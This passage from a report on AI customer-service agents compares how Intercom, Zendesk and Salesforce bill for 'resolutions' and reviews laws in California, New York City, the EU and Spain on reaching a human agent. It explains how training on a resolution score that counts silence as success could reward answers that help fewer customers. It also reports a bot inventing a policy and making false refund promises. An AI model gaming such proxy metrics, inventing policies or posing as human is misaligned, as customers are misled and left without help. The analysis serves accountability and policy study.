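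If the 180 who give up all leave after Fin asks a question rather than gives an answer, they add nothing to the bill. If the 300 transfers are all planned handoffs, they add $297.

### How Zendesk and Salesforce count

Zendesk, another customer service software company, waits until 72 hours have passed without a follow-up. An LLM then reads the conversation and judges whether the agent solved the problem. If so, Zendesk records a "verified resolution" and deducts it from the company's paid allowance. Otherwise it records a "contained resolution," which is free.

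Salesforce sells its own Help Agent for $2 per resolution. *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the rules as explained by Prasad Raje, a senior vice president. To count as resolved, a conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. It must also either end without a transfer to a person or end with explicitly positive feedback. Salesforce charges if the customer goes silent for the rest of the session, which lasts two hours for messages and ten minutes for calls.

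Salesforce advertises that it doesn't charge if a customer "walks away unhappy," but under these rules the customer has to say she is unhappy first. Martin asked what happens if someone closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied, "We have no visibility into why or what they do next."

| | Fin | Zendesk | Salesforce Help Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 24 hours of silence with other help desks | 72 hours without a follow-up | 2 hours for messages, 10 minutes for calls |
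| Second check | None in its terms | An LLM reads the conversation | None in the rules Raje gave |
| Silence after a wrong answer | Charge | Charge only if the LLM approves the answer | Charge |
| Paid resolutions in the example | 580–700 | 400 if the LLM makes no mistakes | 700 |

The Zendesk figure assumes that the 120 returning customers come back within 72 hours through the same channel. Zendesk's earlier rules, described in *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, counted visits through different channels or devices as separate interactions. The Salesforce figure of $1,400, or $3.50 per solved problem, assumes that everyone exchanges enough messages, nobody complains, and returning customers start a new session.

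Zendesk's definition is the best of the three for billing, but its resolution rate became a worse measure in 2026. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the rate used to include only verified resolutions and now includes contained ones too. In the example, the rate would rise from 40% to 58% without the agent helping any more customers. Zendesk also recalculated up to two years of past results, so a manager's chart wouldn't show a jump. Zendesk does show the two kinds separately, and it warned customers that their rate might rise. A month earlier, it had criticized rivals for counting abandoned chats as resolved.

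### Who gains when the customer gives up

Charging for each resolved conversation, rather than for every conversation, gives a vendor a financial reason to improve its agent and lowers the buyer's risk. An Intercom employee made this argument in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, saying the approach "aligns our pricing with our users' success." Intercom says Fin's average resolution rate has risen from 23% at launch to 76%.

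The "users" in that sentence are the companies that buy Fin. Their customers have no part in the contract. Intercom earns 99 cents if a customer gives up silently, but usually nothing if she asks for a person. The buyer pays the 99 cents but avoids the cost of human help, which is usually much larger. Both companies can therefore gain financially when she gives up, unless she stops buying from the company that uses Fin.

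Some buyers object to charges for failures, and bosbeest cared more about stranded customers than about the charge. But a buyer whose customers can't easily leave, like those Dukes and Zhu describe, has little reason to complain when the vendor bills for conversations that customers gave up on as if they were resolved.

The chat's design can also affect how resolutions are counted. In May 2025, bosbeest reported that Intercom's support staff had said the company was phasing out the "That helped" and "Talk to Human" buttons. Customers can still type either message, and a chat without buttons may feel more natural. But if fewer customers type these messages than clicked the buttons, assumed resolutions will make up more of the total.

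Adam Mansfield of UpperEdge, which helps companies negotiate software contracts, advises companies buying from Salesforce to include clear definitions, billing checks and a dispute process in their contracts. These terms protect the buyer. To protect the buyer's customers as well, a contract could cancel the charge for a conversation if the same person contacts the company again about the same problem within a week, through any channel.

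### Slower answers and more resolutions

In a randomized experiment, Intercom slowed Fin's answers. According to Fin's website, the company added delays of 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds to 10% of conversations and none to the rest.

Fin reports that the delays raised the resolution rate by up to two percentage points. Most of the increase came from assumed resolutions, which the researchers had expected because more people leave when they have to wait. On a million conversations, two points would earn Intercom $19,800. Confirmed resolutions also rose by 0.4 points at the longer delays, so a few customers may have trusted a slower answer more.

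The experiment shows that under these rules a vendor can make service worse and charge more for it, even without meaning to. There is no sign that Intercom slows Fin down to make money. It published the result and advertises its newer models as faster.

### Training agents on resolutions

Vendors also use resolution data to train their agents. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought that his team had built a "resolution model" to estimate whether an answer would resolve a customer's question. The team uses these estimates in reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. The score also covers length and formatting, and other LLMs are also used to judge the answers.

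The risk depends on whether the score counts a customer's silence as success. Suppose one style of answer solves the problem for 60 customers out of 100, and the other 40 ask for more help. A second style solves it for only 50, but another 25 believe a wrong answer or give up without replying. If silence counts as success, the first style scores 60 and the second scores 75, so training will favor the second style even though it helps fewer people.

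In *The age of vertical models is here*, Fin's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, describes training on Fin's own conversation data as a "flywheel" that will keep producing better models. If some of that data records failures as successes, later models will learn from those wrong labels.

VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that Fin Apex 1.0, which Intercom trained this way, had a resolution rate of 73.1%, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. That gap is no larger than the increase Intercom got by delaying answers, so the rate alone is weak evidence that Apex helps more people. Intercom also reported that Apex produced 65% fewer invented statements than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which makes a real improvement more likely.

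For the next version, Fin reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer invented statements. Confirmed resolutions are a better measure because a customer's silence doesn't count as one. But a false answer can still count if the customer believes it, since she may thank Fin for a promised refund that never arrives. The Experimentation Edge, another podcast, describes a change that made Fin both more helpful and more likely to make false promises, until engineers corrected its instructions.

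Using simulated callers avoids part of this problem. PolyAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning for voice agents* describes training on simulated callers, each with a reason for calling and an expected resolution. Software can then compare the outcome with that resolution instead of inferring success from how the caller ended the call. The simulated callers still have to behave like real ones, including those who give up without saying why.

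### How accurate the automated checks are

Intercom, Zendesk and Salesforce do not appear to have published how often their judgments of whether a conversation was resolved match what customers report. Without that comparison, a resolution rate can look right even when many individual judgments are wrong.

Suppose an LLM checks the conversations of the 580 people in the example who left and didn't come back. If it approves 90% of the 400 solved conversations and 30% of the 180 failures, it approves 360 successes and 54 failures, for a total of 414. That total is close to the true 400, but 13% of the conversations the company pays for are failures, and the LLM has missed 40 successes.

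The LLM is also likely to approve failures that customers don't notice, such as the policy Cursor's Sam invented. To catch them, it would need the company's actual rules and, for a promised refund, the payment records.

To measure these errors, a vendor could take a random sample of customers, including those who left silently, ask them a week later whether their problem was solved, and check what happened to their orders and refunds.

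## California's right to reach a human agent

On September 28, 2026, California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1609, which requires large companies to let customers ask for a person, regardless of the companies' contracts with AI vendors. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

### What the law requires

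The enacted text, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide. It protects people whose account address is in California. Companies can easily tell from this whom the law protects, but the law may leave out people who have no account. The person in the CFPB's chatbot study who couldn't log in to dispute a debt collector's claim might be one of them.

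A company may not present a customer service chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would probably mistake the chatbot for one, the company must clearly disclose that it is artificial. A 2018 California law bans bots that deceive people to sell them something or influence their vote. The new rule doesn't require proof that the company meant to deceive anyone, so it would cover a support bot with a human name, such as Cursor's Sam, if a large enough company ran it.

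During regular business hours, customers must have a simple way to ask for a person on every channel the company uses for customer service. A menu option or a spoken request is enough. This applies to old telephone menus as well as chatbots. The company must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes of the request;
- give the customer a specific appointment, within one business day, when a person will call or connect.

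Pharmacies have a third option, which is to return the call within one business hour.

The law appears to let the company choose between connecting a customer to a human agent within 15 minutes and offering an appointment. A company could therefore answer every request with an appointment for the next day. An appointment is still better than the callbacks Social Security offers, which come without an estimated time.

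Once a customer has reached a person, the company must try not to keep her waiting more than 15 minutes at a time or more than an hour in total. Requests by email, web form or voicemail have no 15-minute deadline. Companies that take calls must post their number on their website, but those without a phone line don't have to open one.

The law exempts hospitals, lines used only for business customers, and telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's rules. It also exempts credit bureaus, although consumers can't leave them over bad service. Companies aren't liable for failures caused by emergencies, outages or unforeseen events beyond their control.

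Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each one after that. The law doesn't specify whether each late call is a separate violation. If it is, a thousand late calls could cost a company almost $10 million. If all the calls count as a single violation, the penalty would be at most $5,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every five minutes.

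### From five minutes to the next business day

Rick Chavez Zbur, the Democratic assemblymember who wrote the bill, said a pharmacy had kept him on the phone for hours over a basic prescription, according to GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent*. The bill's first detailed version, in March 2026, gave companies five minutes to provide a person. Lobbyists at one point asked for an hour, and he settled on 15 minutes.

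The legislature made many other changes, which CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) traces through successive summaries of the bill.

| | March 2026 | April 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
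| Total hold time | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Who chooses between waiting and an appointment | No appointment option | The customer | Apparently the company |
| Complaint process for people who can't reach an agent | Required | Dropped | Not required |
| Penalties | Up to $10,000 per violation, for a pattern of violations | Up to $10,000 | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 |

The April version would also have required companies to estimate the wait and let customers choose between text, email and phone, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). The enacted law includes neither requirement. The estimate matters because, in Kagan's experiments, showing people the average total time made them more willing to use a bot when waits were long.

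Zbur defended the 15-minute limit by describing someone who calls during a lunch hour and wants to finish before it ends. The option of a next-day appointment, at a time the company can set, does little to help that person.

### Arguments over the time limit

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include customer service staff, sponsored the bill. The union argued that chatbots give scripted answers and trap people in loops, which can leave them without medication or other essential services, and that unregulated use of chatbots could put its members out of work. The union's interest in a law that creates demand for human agents doesn't make its account of the loops wrong. The law may protect fewer union members' jobs than the sponsor hoped, because an agent can be a contractor and can work in any country. The federal bills on call-center location, by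 contrast, would let customers ask for someone in the United States.

A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill throughout. In an April letter, CalChamber (2026) argued that strict limits would make agents rush, leading to mistakes and weaker security. Its example was a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. The agent has to verify the death, the caller's identity and the legal documents, and rushing could let a fraudster take the money.

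The law limits how long customers wait, though, not how long agents talk to them. An agent can spend two hours with the executor as long as the executor isn't on hold for most of it. The coalition has a stronger argument about indirect pressure. A center that misses the 15-minute limit can hire another agent or tell its existing agents to end calls sooner, and the second is cheaper. That would cause the same problems that targets for average handle time have caused for decades.

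The coalition also called the original five- and ten-minute limits infeasible. The staffing formula from the start of this report suggests how demanding each limit would be. The table applies it to the same center as before, with 100 six-minute calls an hour.

| Agents | Answered within 3 minutes | Within 5 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 59% | 70% | 94% |
| 12 | 83% | 92% | 99.7% |
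| 13 | 94% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 14 | 98% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

This center needs 14 agents to meet the usual 20-second target, but with 12 it could still answer almost everyone within 15 minutes. A well-run center could have met even the five-minute limit in an ordinary hour.

Surges are harder to manage. If calls rise to 130 an hour and the center's 12 agents can handle only 120, the queue grows by ten people an hour. Each hour adds about five minutes to the wait, so waits would exceed a five-minute limit after roughly one hour and a 15-minute limit after three. The longer limit gives managers more time to call in staff, and if they can't, they can use the appointment option.

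The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes other objections from Internet.Works, a lobby group for midsize technology companies. The group complained that the bill treated free apps like paid services and required phone support. The version the committee was considering did neither, because it excluded services with a free option and let companies without a phone line use other channels. The group also warned that a company offering a chatbot to a few users would have to provide human support for all its users, and might therefore not offer the chatbot. The final law gives companies little reason to avoid chatbots, because a large business has the same duties whether or not it uses one.

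### Good faith and missing records

In March, the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticized the five-minute version. The libertarian think tank considered the limit too rigid because companies use chatbots partly to cope with changes in demand. It also considered the limit too hard to enforce because companies wouldn't have to record or report response times, so prosecutors would have to rely on complaints.

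The later amendments addressed the first criticism but not the second. The enacted law still doesn't require companies to keep records, and it no longer requires a complaint process. Prosecutors who open an investigation may be able to get waiting times from a company's phone logs, but they first need a reason to investigate. A customer who waited 40 minutes doesn't know whether such waits are common.

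The good-faith standard also makes prosecutors' job harder. A company meets it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that are designed and intended to achieve compliance. This sensibly protects a company that plans its staffing carefully and gets too many calls one afternoon, but it also lets a company with chronic queues argue that answering faster would have been commercially unreasonable. The coalition wanted to remove "designed and intended" because the phrase would require courts to examine a company's intentions. This would also help prosecutors, because internal emails about keeping customers away from agents would count against the company.

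The Reason Foundation proposed a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or by software. This would be closer to what customers want, and it wouldn't penalize a chatbot that works. But even vendors define "resolved" differently. It would also be harder to enforce, because a prosecutor can check a 15-minute limit against a log, but to check resolution she would need to sample customers and find out what happened to their refunds.

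### A person who can't help

Suppose a customer wants a $50 charge refunded. She asks the chatbot for a person and reaches one after 14 minutes. That person is polite but can offer only a $20 credit.

The company appears to have complied, because the law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct service or support, and doesn't require the agent to have any authority. In June, CalChamber asked whether the 15-minute limit meant any live representative or only one capable of resolving the issue. The legislature left the question open. When the bill passed the Assembly, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur said people deserve to reach "a real person who can help," according to his office's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026), but the enacted text doesn't guarantee that the person can help.

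If the agent agrees to transfer a customer to a manager, the limits on holds apply. She could wait 14 minutes for the first agent and then an hour across four transfers, 74 minutes in all, without the company exceeding any limit, assuming the first wait doesn't count toward the hour. If the agent refuses, she has no further rights under this law. AOL's customers also reached human agents, but those agents could earn bonuses by not canceling accounts.

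The limits on holds could still help indirectly. In Dukes and Zhu's model, restricting what first-level agents can pay no longer saves money once escalating is easy enough. A company that obeyed the limits might then give its agents more authority. It might also tell them to stop offering transfers.

Amending the law to require that someone qualified answer within 15 minutes would be expensive for rare problems. A team of specialists who receive ten six-minute calls an hour would need two people to answer nearly all of them in time, and they would be idle half the time, compared with a sixth of the time for the general team of 12 in the table. The law could instead use an option it already contains by letting any agent answer and requiring that agent to either fix the problem or book an appointment with someone who has the authority to decide it.

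### New York City's proposed rules

On October 20, 2026, New York City's consumer protection agency proposed rules that address unhelpful answers more directly. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rules would apply to any company doing business in the city, and to any system in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating. Companies would have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner." They could not repeatedly send people to menus that don't address their question, or give them irrelevant or incorrect answers.

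According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, companies would have to disclose at the start that the customer isn't dealing with a human, even on a phone menu. California requires a disclosure only when people are likely to be fooled. New York's version is simpler to check, though few callers need to be told that a phone menu is automated.

Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, describes a rule under which a single step, such as pressing zero, would put customers in a queue for a person, with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback within a stated time. The city would presume that a company with no route to a person was breaking the rule unless the company proved otherwise.

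New York would also require the records that California left out. At least once a year, companies would have to count how many automated interactions they resolved without a transfer, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would expose some interactions wrongly counted as resolved, but it would miss customers who gave up or came back later. The records also wouldn't show whether the person a customer reached had fixed anything, as Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* points out, so a company could meet the requirements while still sending customers to an agent with no power to help.

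Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for the third and later violations, much less than California's. But violators would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed, which could cost far more. Another provision would stop companies from blaming the technology they used as a defense for violating any of the agency's rules, as Aesthetify tried to do in Germany.

The agency scheduled a public hearing for November 19 and doesn't appear to have adopted the rules since.

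### The European Union and Spain

The EU right to human intervention that was in the news in July 2026 covers only financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as an insurance policy or a bank account opened online. It comes from Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which has applied since June 19, 2026. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, the customer can ask for and get a person before signing the contract, but after signing she can do so only in justified cases. The person must use the same language as the information she received before the contract.

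The directive sets no time limit in minutes. It is meant to ensure that customers understand what they are buying, so a person who can explain the contract is enough. It does not cover someone disputing an airline refund or trying to replace a broken laptop.

Spain's Law 10/2025 is much broader, covering large companies in general and providers of essential services such as energy and water. Companies may not rely on automated systems alone. When callers ask for a person, companies must answer 95% of those calls in under three minutes on average. In the staffing table, 13 agents just miss that standard and 14 meet it, so it is about as demanding as the industry's usual target. Companies also have to answer complaints within 15 working days. That deadline helps the customer with the $50 charge more than a quick greeting does, because the company has to give her a decision, even if it rejects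 her complaint.

| | Speed | Disclosure of automation | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | If people are likely to be misled | No requirement that the person can help |
| New York City (proposed) | "Reasonable and timely," with an estimated wait | Always, at the start | No repeated irrelevant or wrong answers |
| EU, distance financial services | No fixed limit | Separate rules in the EU's AI Act | An adequate explanation of the contract |
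| Spain | 95% of calls in under three minutes on average | Separate rules in the EU's AI Act | An answer to complaints within 15 working days |

### Evidence on effects

None of these rules has a track record yet. California's law hasn't taken effect, New York's is still only a proposal, the EU right is less than six months old, and Spain gave companies until late December 2026 to adapt.

California's legislators relied mostly on surveys. The Assembly committee cited an Ipsos poll in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 35% said chatbots solved their problems effectively. These answers show that people want a human option, but they don't show how a 15-minute limit would affect them. New York's agency cited a more useful survey, done by Gartner in 2023, which separates types of problem. Customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only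 17% of billing disputes. This supports making it easy to reach a person for disputes about money in particular, although the survey was done before most companies had LLM agents.

Taobao's late takeovers are only weak evidence for letting customers reach a person early, because those customers were already angry. The law could also make email service worse, because it sets a deadline for calls and chats but not for email. A company short of staff may let emails pile up, as the IRS did with letters when it had a phone target to meet.

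Companies are already responding. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026) quotes an interview in which Klestoff, a lawyer, predicted that such laws would reduce the savings from automation but not end companies' interest in it.

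The law applies based on a customer's account address, so a national company may give Californians a faster route to a person than it gives people in Nevada. Researchers could compare how the two groups' refunds and repeat contacts change after January 1, 2027, to see whether the faster route solves more problems. If companies extend the California rules to everyone, researchers could instead compare businesses just above and just below $500 million in revenue. Either comparison would need data that the law doesn't require companies to collect.
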